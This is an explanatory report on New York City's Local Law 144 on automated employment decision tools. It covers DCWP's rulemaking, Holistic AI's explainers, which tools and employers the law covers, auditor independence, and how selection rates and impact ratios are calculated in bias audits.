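# Ayesha Gulley's explainers on New York City Local Law 144 and its rulemaking

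## Gulley, Holistic AI and the making of the rules

Local Law 144 is a 2021 New York City law that bars employers from using automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and between September 2022 and April 2023 it wrote the rules that settled what the law meant in practice. Employers had to prepare while those rules were still changing. Holistic AI, an AI governance firm where Ayesha Gulley has held policy roles, was one of the companies that explained the changes to them.

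### What the law requires, and why

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are software that scores, classifies or recommends people and substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer or employment agency may use such a tool only after a bias audit no more than a year old, and must publish information about the audit and give certain notices to candidates or employees. The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021. The law firm Akin Gump, in *New NYC Law Passed on Preventing Bias in Automated Employment Assessments* (2022), connected it to civil rights groups' concern that machine learning may discriminate against women and minorities. *Regulating the Robots* (2022), by Airlie Hilliard, a senior researcher at Holistic AI, gives the well-known example of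 Amazon, which scrapped a recruitment tool that was biased against women whose CVs contained the word "women's".

An earlier version of the bill put the duty on sellers of these tools. According to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*, a developer would have had to show a recent audit and offer buyers a new one every year at no extra cost. The final law instead regulates the employers who use the tools. This later caused problems because the vendor usually has the software, while the employer usually has whatever data exist on candidates' race and sex.

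The audit looks for disparate impact, a marked difference in outcomes between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. A résumé screener can have a disparate impact without any rule about race or sex. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool advances (the selection rate) and divides it by the highest group's rate. In a worked example from DCWP's notice, a tool advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an "impact ratio" of 0.84. "Bias audit" is too broad a name for a test that covers one kind of bias and only race and gender, so *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law in operation, prefers "disparate impact audit".

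### Gulley and the company's explainers

Gulley came to Holistic AI from the Internet Society, a nonprofit where Gulley advised policymakers on the importance of strong encryption. A biography on the OECD's AI policy site gives Gulley's title as Senior Policy Associate and lists AI regulation, fairness and compute governance among Gulley's research interests. Holistic AI's contributor page gives the title as Policy Product Manager. Gulley studied law as an undergraduate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and took a master's degree in technology policy at University College London.

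Gulley's own part in explaining Local Law 144 is hard to establish. The contributor page credits Gulley with 25 articles but shows only five, none of them about the law. A search for explainers of the law under Gulley's byline found none. The closest signed works are a co-written OECD post and a journal article. The OECD post, from December 2023, discusses comprehensive audits as a possible requirement for complying with some regulations. The article, Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues' *Bias audit laws* (2024), appeared more than a year after enforcement began.

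Hilliard signed several of the explainers, including *Regulating the Robots*, a report on the January 2023 hearing and a guide for employers outside the city, *Navigating New York City's Local Law 144* (2024). A post of 26 September 2022 on the first draft of the rules, *New York City Government Proposes Changes to the Mandatory Bias Audit Law*, carries only the company's name. The posts on the first hearing, the first postponement and the revised draft are unsigned. According to Holistic AI's *Deep Dive into the NYC Bias Audit Law*, the speakers at the company's webinar on the law on 15 March 2023 were Hilliard, the chief executive Adriano Koshiyama and a lawyer from Crowell & Moring. It seems fairest to treat all of this as the company's account of the law, without crediting any of it to Gulley in particular.

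The company also had a commercial interest in the law, having built an audit platform specifically for it. Koshiyama and Emre Kazim founded Holistic AI out of research at University College London, according to the company's *Our Foundation*. A case study on the British government's website, *Holistic AI: NYC Bias Audits*, describes the platform as a way to conduct independent audits. The explainers promoted this business quite directly. In the unsigned post on the revised draft, Holistic AI told readers that the delay gave them time to commission an audit, "particularly if you were planning on doing an internal audit", and gave an address to write to. The revised draft had just ruled out internal audits, so every employer who had planned one was now a possible customer.

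None of that makes the explainers wrong, and most of what they report can be checked against the city's documents. They are less reliable for dates, because the company edited some of them after publication. Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Date Postponed* announces the first postponement, which moved enforcement to April 2023, but now gives the date as 5 July 2023. *Regulating the Robots*, dated July 2022, also gives the July 2023 date, about nine months before the city announced it. The post on the revised draft gives 21 January 2023 as the date of the second hearing, which took place on 23 January. The city's notices and the law firms' bulletins from the time are safer sources for dates.

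### The first draft

The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but its text left many questions unanswered. In *Regulating the Robots*, Hilliard asked who was qualified to audit, which statistics an auditor should use and whether meeting the legal minimum would be enough. Two vendors, pymetrics and HireVue, had already published audits of their tools. The pymetrics audit examined the code behind the algorithms, while HireVue's relied on discussions with stakeholders about how the company found and reduced bias. Employers could not tell which kind of audit the city would want.

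DCWP published its first proposed rules on 23 September 2022, "a mere 100 days" before the law took effect, in the words of Morgan Lewis' *NYC Postpones Enforcement of AI Bias Law Until April 2023* (2023). Commenters complained about the short window, but they also disagreed about what the rules should do, as the submissions on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) show:

- The New York Civil Liberties Union thought the draft covered too few tools. An employer could run two tools with equal weight, it pointed out, and neither would count.
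- NYU Langone Health wanted an exemption for health care. The hospital system had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and it objected to giving candidates ten business days' notice before using a tool.
- HireVue asked the city to hold off enforcement until six months after the final rules.
- Parity, a firm that audits models, warned that pooled figures can hide discrimination. A tool might treat nursing applicants fairly and discriminate heavily among engineers, and still look acceptable once the two sets of numbers were added together.
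- Mike Fetzer, commenting as an individual, noticed that the draft seemed to let a vendor or an employer audit its own tool, provided that different staff did the work.

Several people raised the problem of missing data. Vendors often avoid collecting data on candidates' race and sex, partly for privacy reasons, and candidates may decline to provide it. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion, and that the job seekers the law was meant to protect were hardly in it.

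In its comment of 23 October, Holistic AI mostly asked for clarification. The draft's worked examples broke the results down by sex and race together (Black women, Asian men and so on), but the text of the rules did not plainly require this, so the company asked whether it was mandatory or only good practice. It warned that impact ratios become unreliable when groups are small, and suggested that a two-standard-deviation test, which checks whether a gap is larger than chance would ordinarily produce, might suit such cases better. It also objected to comparing groups' average scores, the draft's method for tools that give scores. One extreme score can move an average a long way, and two groups with the same average can have very different spreads.

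DCWP had scheduled a hearing for 24 October but moved it to 4 November to find a virtual platform that could hold more people. More than 270 attended and at least fifteen spoke, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The comments ran to roughly 180 pages, according to another firm, Seyfarth. The department listened without answering questions, as Holistic AI's *Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Public Hearing* reported, and it gave no firm date for the final rules. On 9 December, about three weeks before enforcement was due to begin, the department postponed it to 15 April 2023. It cited the volume of comments, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). It also planned a second hearing.

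### The revised draft and the second hearing

The revised rules, released on 23 December, tightened the definition of a covered tool, required an auditor from outside both the employer and the vendor, and replaced average scores with a calculation based on the median. They also made the combined breakdown by sex and race mandatory, which answered Holistic AI's question. The company got the change it wanted on averages, though it is impossible to say how much its comment mattered, because DCWP attributed the revisions to issues raised in the comments generally.

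Holistic AI also objected to the median. Its written comment of 20 January 2023, listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, again raised the problem of small samples and added that the new calculation "can be fooled by bimodal distributions", meaning scores that cluster around two values. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* gives an example. Suppose men all score around 50, while half the women score around 25 and the other half around 75. The median for everyone is 50, and about half of each sex scores above it, so the audit finds no disparity. But if the employer hires only the top fifth, nearly everyone it hires will be a woman. This weakness matters because employers seldom hire half of their applicants. The arithmetic is correct, although the company had a commercial reason to point out the problem, as the post ends by recommending its own library of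 alternative measures.

The transcript of the 23 January hearing (DCWP, 2023) lists ten speakers, none of them from Holistic AI. Much of the argument at the hearing was about who may audit. Jason Albert of ADP, a large payroll and human resources company, wanted the city to once again allow in-house auditors who had not helped develop the tool, arguing that they know the systems best and that the outside audit industry is young. He also asked for a short delay in enforcement. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, a nonprofit, wanted a stricter standard of independence, modelled on financial auditing.

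In *Key Takeaways from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Second Public Hearing* (2023), Hilliard reported "overwhelming support" for outside auditors, with one attendee dissenting. The written comments were more divided. In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce sided with ADP, arguing that third-party auditors had no common standards or certifications, so hiring one did not guarantee the quality of the audit. Hilliard's explainer came from a company that sells outside audits, so it was perhaps unlikely to include that objection.

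The definition of a covered tool drew wider criticism. Shea Brown of BABL AI, another auditing firm, told the hearing that most tools assist people and that employers very rarely let software decide alone or overrule a person. Brown said an employer could escape the audit by calling the tool's output one factor among many. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, made much the same argument in writing, and Data & Society (2023), a research institute, objected that the revision had narrowed the definition further by deleting two words. The Chamber of Commerce wanted an even narrower definition. Merve Hickok, founder of AIethicist.org, warned that the law would be "born still" if employers' groups diluted the definitions and removed the duty to publish results.

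Stoyanovich pointed out that an audit for disparate impact does not test whether a tool works, a gap that no change to the definitions would have fixed. Stoyanovich and colleagues had tested Crystal, a personality assessment, and found that it frequently produced different profiles from the same résumé depending on whether the file was a PDF or plain text. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still be useless to the employer and unfair to the applicant.

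### The final rules

DCWP announced the final rules on 6 April 2023 and postponed enforcement again, to 5 July. The announcement came less than ten days before the April deadline, as consultants Dave Schmidt and Bre Timko noted in *Delay Announced for the Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144*. They quoted the notice on the department's website, which gave the new date in a single sentence and no reason for the delay. The rules took effect on 6 May, according to Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023). Employers therefore had 90 days between the final text and enforcement, about half of what HireVue had asked for.

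The final text partly satisfied those who wanted broader coverage by widening the definition of machine learning and related techniques. It kept the narrow test of when a tool "substantially assists" a decision, which had been the critics' main objection. NYU Langone, which had submitted nearly the same comment twice, still had to comply with the ten-day notice requirement. Holistic AI got part of what it wanted on small samples, since auditors could now exclude groups that made up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios. But because the limit is based on a group's share of the data, a group of a few people can exceed it in a small audit. The median calculation did not change.

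Employers kept asking what the rules meant. Holistic AI later recounted that DCWP held roundtables in late May with businesses, civil and worker rights advocates, and the industry. On 29 June, six days before enforcement began, DCWP published *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which answered frequently asked questions.

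## Which tools and employers the law covers

Before an employer arranges an audit, it has to work out whether its software is an AEDT. That depends on both the software and how the employer uses it, so the same résumé screener can need an audit at one company but not at another.

### The definition

The New York City Administrative Code (2021), which now contains the law, defines an AEDT as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in an employment decision, which means screening candidates for jobs or employees for promotion within the city. A tool that fails any of these conditions needs no audit, so the law does not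 cover software that sets pay or selects people for layoffs.

The Code also lists tools that are not AEDTs, including junk email filters, firewalls, calculators and spreadsheets. This loosely worded exclusion applies to tools that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" a decision and do not materially affect people. The Code therefore neither clearly covers nor expressly excludes a tool that merely supports a decision, so DCWP had to specify in its rules which tools the law covers.

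The rules give machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics and artificial intelligence a single definition. DCWP describes them as mathematical, computer-based techniques that generate a prediction, such as a candidate's likelihood of success, or a classification, such as a sorting by skill. A computer must also identify, at least in part, the inputs and how much each one counts, to make the result more accurate. If a recruiter decides that a degree earns ten points and each year of experience earns two, software that only adds up those points does not meet the definition, because a person chose everything in the formula. The software would meet it if it had calculated from data on past hires how many points a degree should earn.

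The first draft of the rules, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), also required the developer to refine the model through cross-validation or with training and testing data. Both methods check a model on data it has not learned from. With a train/test split, the developer fits the model to one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this several times, holding back a different part each time.

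DCWP kept this requirement in the second draft and removed it from the final rules. It was an odd requirement for a law about bias, because a vendor that fitted a model to all its data and never tested it could have argued that its tool needed no audit. Mike Fetzer wanted DCWP to narrow the definition instead. In a January 2023 comment on DCWP's rule page, Fetzer proposed using Congress's definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning and deleting "statistical modelling" and "data analytics". DCWP could hardly have deleted those terms by rule, since they are in the law itself.

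Holistic AI's *NYC's DCWP Adopts Final Rules on Local Law 144* correctly told employers that the requirement had been removed, but wrongly stated that the second draft had introduced it. This error did not affect what employers had to do.

A simplified output can be a rating of someone's technical skills, a tag on a résumé, a recommendation to interview or a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job. DCWP added tags and rankings, which are not in the law's own list. It also excluded tools that only translate or transcribe, such as software that turns a recorded interview into text, though the law can still cover software that scores that text.

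In Holistic AI's *10 Things You Need to Know About the NYC Mandatory Bias Audits*, Hilliard (2023) lists examples that fit this definition: résumé screeners, video interviews, game-based and image-based assessments, and systems that rank candidates. Hilliard adds that an algorithm must do the scoring or evaluating, so a video interview that only a recruiter watches does not count.

The list is a fair guide to which products can be AEDTs, but the post is much less helpful on when they count as AEDTs. It never sets out DCWP's test of substantial assistance, and it describes an AEDT as a tool used "to aid or automate decision making", which is much broader than the law. A reader could easily conclude that every scored video interview needs an audit. An employer who made that mistake would spend money on unnecessary audits but would not break the law. Hilliard's later guide for employers outside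 the city does set out the test.

### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

Under the final rules, an employer uses a tool to substantially assist or replace human discretion if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

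Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview 70%. The employer considers more than the score, and the score does not outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit unless it also lets the score overrule the interviewer. If the employer instead divides that 70% equally among an interview, a reference check and a writing test, the 30% score outweighs each of them, and the employer needs an audit. The rule compares the tool with each other criterion separately, so a tool can meet the test with well under half the weight. A tie does not meet the test, so the New York Civil Liberties Union complained that if an employer weighted two tools equally, neither would need an audit.

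To stay outside the law, the employer with the 30/70 split also has to interview everyone. If it uses the score to decide who gets an interview, it relies on the score alone at that stage, whatever weight the score has later. DCWP states in its FAQ that the law applies to screening "at any point in the hiring or promotion process", and the final rules include an example of an employer that needs an audit even though it uses its tool only for early résumé screening. This brings a lot of hiring under the law. NYU Langone could not have interviewed everyone who applied, and an employer in that position that uses software to screen applicants first will find it hard to argue that the score was a minor factor.

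However, screening begins only when someone applies. The rules define a candidate as a person who has applied for a specific position in the format the employer requires. The first draft described screening as a decision about whether "someone" should advance, and the second draft replaced "someone" with candidates for employment and employees up for promotion. In the FAQ, DCWP concluded that an employer does not need an audit or a notice to use a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications.

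So an employer could use the same ranking software to search a résumé database for people to invite and to rank the people who apply, and only the second use could require an audit. This is a gap, because a tool that tends to pass over Black engineers when it searches a database keeps them from becoming candidates, and the audit's figures will not include the people it passes over.

### The dispute over the narrow test

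The first draft of the rules was broader. It covered using a tool to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but DCWP dropped "or modify" in a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). Data & Society protested the deletion. The words mattered because software often changes a recruiter's mind without reversing a decision. For example, a recruiter might see a low score and move an applicant from the "yes" pile to the "maybe" pile. That could have made the tool an AEDT under the first draft, but it probably does not under the final rules.

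Even with those words included, the law firm Proskauer thought the test limited the law to a "narrow set of circumstances". Its *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* advised that the law likely did not cover a tool unless the tool's output was the only factor or the most significant one.

In its December notice, DCWP explained the change only as a wish "to ensure it is focused", and it used nearly the same words in the final notice. A narrower definition has some merit. "Substantially" has to exclude something, and if "modify" had stayed, almost any score that a recruiter looked at might have counted. A broad definition could also push employers back to methods that nobody audits. A commenter on the second draft, identified only as Tim, argued that recruiters scan a CV for ten seconds, decide on instinct and keep no record of why, and that even an imperfect skills test is fairer. Local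 Law 144 does not cover recruiters who decide this way, though they are still subject to anti-discrimination law.

The critics have the better argument about the text, though. In ordinary English, a score that makes up 30% of a hiring decision substantially assists that decision. Relying on the output alone and letting it overrule people both look more like replacing human judgment than assisting it. The second item on DCWP's list therefore has to cover nearly all of what "assist" means, but it includes only tools whose output is weighted more heavily than any other criterion.

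The test also depends on facts that the employer controls and outsiders rarely see. Few recruiters give explicit weights to what they consider. A manager who receives 500 applicants in ranked order and reads only the top 20 is relying heavily on the ranking, even if company policy describes it as one input among many. Shea Brown and others warned at the second hearing that employers could escape the law this way, with a person nominally in charge while the software did most of the selecting. On a strict reading, this employer has let the tool screen out 480 people and needs an audit, but the employer itself first decides whether the law applies. Researchers later found that few employers had published audits, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company falls outside the definition or is ignoring the law.

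### Which jobs and employers

The law applies to the use of an AEDT "in the city", a phrase DCWP did not explain until the FAQ. For an employer, it means that the job is at an office in New York City at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with an office there. An employment agency is covered if it is in the city or is filling either kind of job.

A fully remote job tied to a Manhattan office therefore requires an audit even if every applicant lives in Ohio, while one tied to a Chicago office does not, even if the person hired will work from Brooklyn. A Manhattan agency that uses an AEDT to fill a post in Dallas needs an audit, although a Dallas employer filling the same post directly would not. DCWP did not explain how to determine which office a remote job is associated with, so a company with several offices may have some room to choose.

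An employer has to notify only candidates and employees who live in the city. Someone who lives in New Jersey and applies for a job in midtown Manhattan is assessed by an audited tool but has no right to a notice under this law.

Holistic AI's explainers tend to blur the difference between where a candidate lives and where the job is. Hilliard's July 2023 post first describes the law as covering candidates who live in New York City, then gives the FAQ's test of where the job is, and returns to residence in its closing section. The later guide is clearer, but it overstates the change when it says the FAQ moved the focus from where candidates live to where the position is. The law defines an employment decision as screening "within the city" and deals with residence in its notice provisions, so the FAQ mostly settled an ambiguity. Relying on the explainers could be expensive for an employer,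 which might have counted only its New York residents and skipped an audit it needed for commuters and remote staff.

### Who is responsible

Employers and employment agencies must make sure a tool has been audited before they use it. The vendor that made the tool has no such duty under the law. A vendor may still arrange an audit for its customers and coordinate the data collection, which is often practical because one vendor can serve hundreds of employers with the same product.

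DCWP's FAQ could mislead readers about whether a vendor can do a bias audit of its own tool. The agency answers "Yes", then explains that the vendor can have an independent auditor do one. The final rules bar anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool from being that auditor. In a July 2023 post, Hilliard correctly tells employers that vendors can procure audits for them but that the employer "is responsible for compliance".

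In a later guide, Hilliard notes that a New Zealand vendor whose customers use its tool in New York may commission an audit as part of its service, and takes this as a sign that the law has "a truly global reach". The vendor is under real commercial pressure to do so, but the legal duty stays with the New York employer, which breaks the law if it uses the tool without an audit.

Putting the duty on employers makes some sense, since only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score. A vendor cannot truthfully promise that its product is outside the law, because the next customer may use it as the only filter. But the employer then has to answer for software it may know little about.

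### AI agents

The city wrote the law and the rules before employers began to use large language models widely in hiring. In *Does NYC Local Law 144 apply to agentic AI HR systems?*, Hilliard (2025) argues that the law can still apply, depending on how employers use them, to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

The text supports this. The definition isn't limited to older kinds of software, and one of DCWP's examples, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews, is close to what a hiring agent does. An employer's argument for avoiding the audit weakens as it delegates more of the decision. An agent that reads applications and books interviews with the people it prefers, without a recruiter choosing among them, clearly meets the test because the employer relies on its output alone.

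Agents that do less are harder to classify. An agent that searches the web for promising engineers and writes to them is outside the law for the same reason as a search of a résumé bank. An agent that gives a recruiter a written summary of each applicant, with no score or recommendation, might not produce a simplified output, even if the details it includes determine the recruiter's decision. DCWP's FAQ dates from June 2023 and does not address agents or summaries.

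### The definition in 2026

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not appear to have changed the definition since. Its rule page lists only the rule it began enforcing in July 2023, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still refers employers to the original law, rule and FAQ. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advises companies to inventory their AEDTs. It describes the department's proposed rules on junk fees and AI chatbots but does not list a new AEDT rule among them.

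New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders the city's information technology department to study how AEDTs and other algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. The law takes its definition of AEDT unchanged from the Administrative Code and does not mention the three-part test that DCWP wrote for its own rules. The city's researchers may therefore be free to count as AEDTs some tools that a private employer could leave unaudited.

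## How the bias audit is calculated and published

The arithmetic of a bias audit is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The results depend much more on who counts the applicants and which applicants they include.

### Who may be the auditor

In its first draft, DCWP defined an independent auditor as someone "not involved in using or developing" the tool. Its worked examples had a vendor auditing its own product and an employer auditing its own scores, so commenters had good reason to think an in-house audit would do. DCWP rewrote the definition after the first hearing. Under the final rules, DCWP requires an auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and rules out anyone who:

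- has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- works, at any point during the audit, for the vendor or for any employer or agency that wants to use the tool;
- has, at any point during the audit, a direct financial interest or a material indirect one in any of those businesses.

DCWP also changed the vendor example so that the vendor gives its data to an independent auditor. It stated in its slides for auditors, *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), that a business using or developing a tool cannot conduct the audit. Holistic AI correctly told employers the same in its post on the revised draft.

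The ban on people who worked on the tool is permanent, while the other two apply only during the audit. A salesperson who once sold the tool can never audit it, but someone who left the vendor's payroll office last month can. The rules do not mention the auditor's fee, which can hardly count as a financial interest, because then no one could be paid to audit. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing consultancy, argued in a comment on DCWP's first draft that paid auditors who want repeat business have a reason to keep the client happy, so the city should employ its own auditors to check the audits.

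The rules also set no test of competence for auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked for professional standards in its comment on DCWP's second draft, but the final rules contain none. DCWP doesn't keep a list of approved auditors either.

### Whose data

An audit must normally use historical data, which comes from employers' actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, which helps when each has only a few hundred applicants. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The contributors do not have to have hired for similar jobs, so a pooled result may be a poor guide to how the tool performs for any one of them.

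If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that isn't historical. Statisticians normally use "significant" to describe a difference, not an audit, and DCWP has set no threshold, so the decision is left to the auditor. In DCWP's examples, an agency with six months of insufficient data may use test data, but an employer with three years of sufficient data may not.

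The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked whether simulated data would count as test data. DCWP's FAQ does not directly address this, but it sets no requirements for test data, so simulated data seems to be allowed if the published summary explains its source.

Many employers have plenty of applicants but no record of their race or sex, and DCWP does not let them infer either. The usual method guesses race from surname and address, and Parity, a model-auditing firm, had warned that it would work badly in a city where Black and white people named John Smith may share a zip code. Employers without demographic data can use test data instead, and Holistic AI suggested recruiting people through online panels to take the assessment and report their own sex and race. This avoids guessing, but an employer with three years of real candidates could then publish an audit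 based entirely on other people. Panel members have no job at stake and may not resemble the employer's applicants.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe further problems with the data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells audit software for this law. They write that companies could use "any dataset, from anywhere, and for any time range". This overlooks the rules' preference for historical data, but they are right that the rules set no limits on dates or places. The mix of applicants in some published audits made them doubt that the data came from New York. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. That would make audits more relevant but leave them with less data, and would probably push more employers towards test data.

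Their other concern is that auditors depend on whatever data the client provides. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems and run them together with the developers and auditors, to check that the data match the real system. This seems the more valuable proposal, because even a completely independent auditor can get the wrong answer from falsified data.

### The categories

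The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). DCWP's tables list two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American (which includes Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (which includes Native Hawaiians) and people of more than one race. The auditor calculates results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each of the 14 combinations of the two.

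In a post on protected characteristics, Holistic AI lists the race categories correctly but states that the sex categories are "male, female, and other", reasoning that the EEOC had recently added two gender options to its classification. The rules do not support this, since DCWP's tables have only male and female rows. Hilliard, writing for the same company in July 2023, also lists only those two. An auditor may add a third row because the rules set a minimum, but an employer who trusted the post might reject a valid audit for lacking one. The post also expands GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as the "Gender Data Protection Regulation", so it may not have been edited carefully.

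The rules do not specify how to count an applicant who gives another answer. That person may end up in the "unknown" total, which the auditor reports but leaves out of the calculations. The rules set no maximum for this total, which is 250 in DCWP's first worked example. Chen pointed out that people do not withhold this information at random, so a large unknown group could distort the results.

The link to the federal form may also become a problem. Local Law 144 requires testing for the categories that employers must report on that form. The EEOC voted to publish a proposal to end the reporting requirement, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026), which urges readers to object, dates the vote to 21 July 2026. If the requirement ends, an employer could argue that no categories remain, and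 the city might have to list them in the law itself.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses two formulas:

Selection rate = number of people in the group who move forward ÷ number in the group who applied

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the white men, 30 of the white women, 30 of the Black men and 50 of the Black women.

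| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.0 |
| White | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Black | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.0 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| White women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |

The tool shows no disparity by sex or race alone, but white women and Black men pass at only 60% of the rate of white men and Black women. The combined categories are worth calculating because they reveal this disparity.

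The worked example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) contains a mistake. Its race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, for a ratio of 0.97. Its combined table lists 395 Hispanic men and women, 172 of them selected. Leaving out 13 applicants can lower the number selected by at most 13, but the tables differ by 32. The combined figures match the totals for men and women, so they are probably correct, and they give a ratio of about 0.84. The mistake was already in DCWP's second draft, and the department did not correct it before issuing the final rules.

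Some tools sort people into types, such as leadership styles, instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the auditor repeats the calculations for each type, using the share of each group assigned to that type as the selection rate.

For other tools, the selection rate can include human decisions. DCWP's definition counts people "selected to move forward", and in its example an employer selects 40 of 100 Hispanic women for interviews "after use of an AEDT". If recruiters overrule some of the tool's choices, the rate reflects their decisions as well as the tool's. Parity warned that a manager who cares about diversity could mask a discriminatory algorithm's bias in the figures, and that a prejudiced manager could make a fair algorithm look biased.

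### No pass mark

Neither the law nor the rules set an acceptable ratio. DCWP's FAQ confirms that the law does not require "any specific actions" after a bad result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could presumably help someone who sues under them.

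The federal four-fifths rule appears nowhere in Local Law 144, but readers often use it as a pass mark. Under this rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The choice is natural because the impact ratio is the same calculation, and DCWP describes its method as consistent with the EEOC guidelines behind the rule. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino even write that the law "relies on" the rule, though they say it does not enforce it.

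It is also a fairly crude standard. According to Chen, it dates from a 1971 meeting of a California commission, where one camp wanted 70% and another 90%, and regulators meant it only for deciding which cases to examine first. Courts have since held that a ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient to show discrimination. Fred Oswald of Rice University gave DCWP two examples of how the standard can mislead. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the test, although they differ by half a percentage point. Rates of 76% and 95% pass, although the tool rejects 24% of one group and only 5% of the other.

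The EEOC may soon drop the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, apparently the same ones. The city's formulas would remain because DCWP wrote them out in full, but the 80% benchmark would lose its official source.

### Small groups

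DCWP's first example shows that a ratio can mean little when a group is small. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the audit data. The summary must still include the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

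Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish this option because it lets auditors ignore the people most exposed to bias. They write that the law "systematically excludes" several communities. That is too strong, since leaving a group out is optional and its figures still appear. But their census figures show that if applicants matched the city's population, six of the 14 combined groups would fall below 2% and could be left out, including both men and women of two or more races.

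Basing the limit on a group's share of the data causes problems in both large and small audits. In a pooled audit of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. In DCWP's second example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, in place of a white man for example, the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores.

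### Tools that give scores

A tool that scores everyone from 0 to 100 has no selection rate until someone chooses a cut-off. The first draft of the rules needed no cut-off because it divided each group's average score by the highest group's average. In DCWP's example at the time, Hispanic women averaged 47 and the top groups 86, which gave a ratio of 0.55.

Averages suit this calculation badly. If the vendor added 100 points to every score, the candidates would stay in exactly the same order, but the ratio would rise to 0.79. Holistic AI's post on the revised draft explains that the four-fifths rule was designed for selection rates, and that people doubted whether a similar ratio made sense for continuous scores. The revised rules turn scores into something like a pass or fail:

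Scoring rate = number of people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ number in the group

Impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate

Extreme scores and changes of scale no longer affect the impact ratio, since only the order of the candidates counts. Ties can still make the ratio undefined. If a tool gives more than half of all applicants the top mark, that mark is the median and nobody scores above it, so every scoring rate is zero and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

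Using the median tests only one cut-off, which is why it failed in Holistic AI's example of men and women. It can also fail when the scores don't form two clusters. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each group score above the median, but the top 20 scorers all come from the first group. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, yet an employer who hires the top 20 hires nobody from the second group. Real cut-offs can be far from the median. NYU Langone's figures, for example, work out at about one position for every 29 applications.

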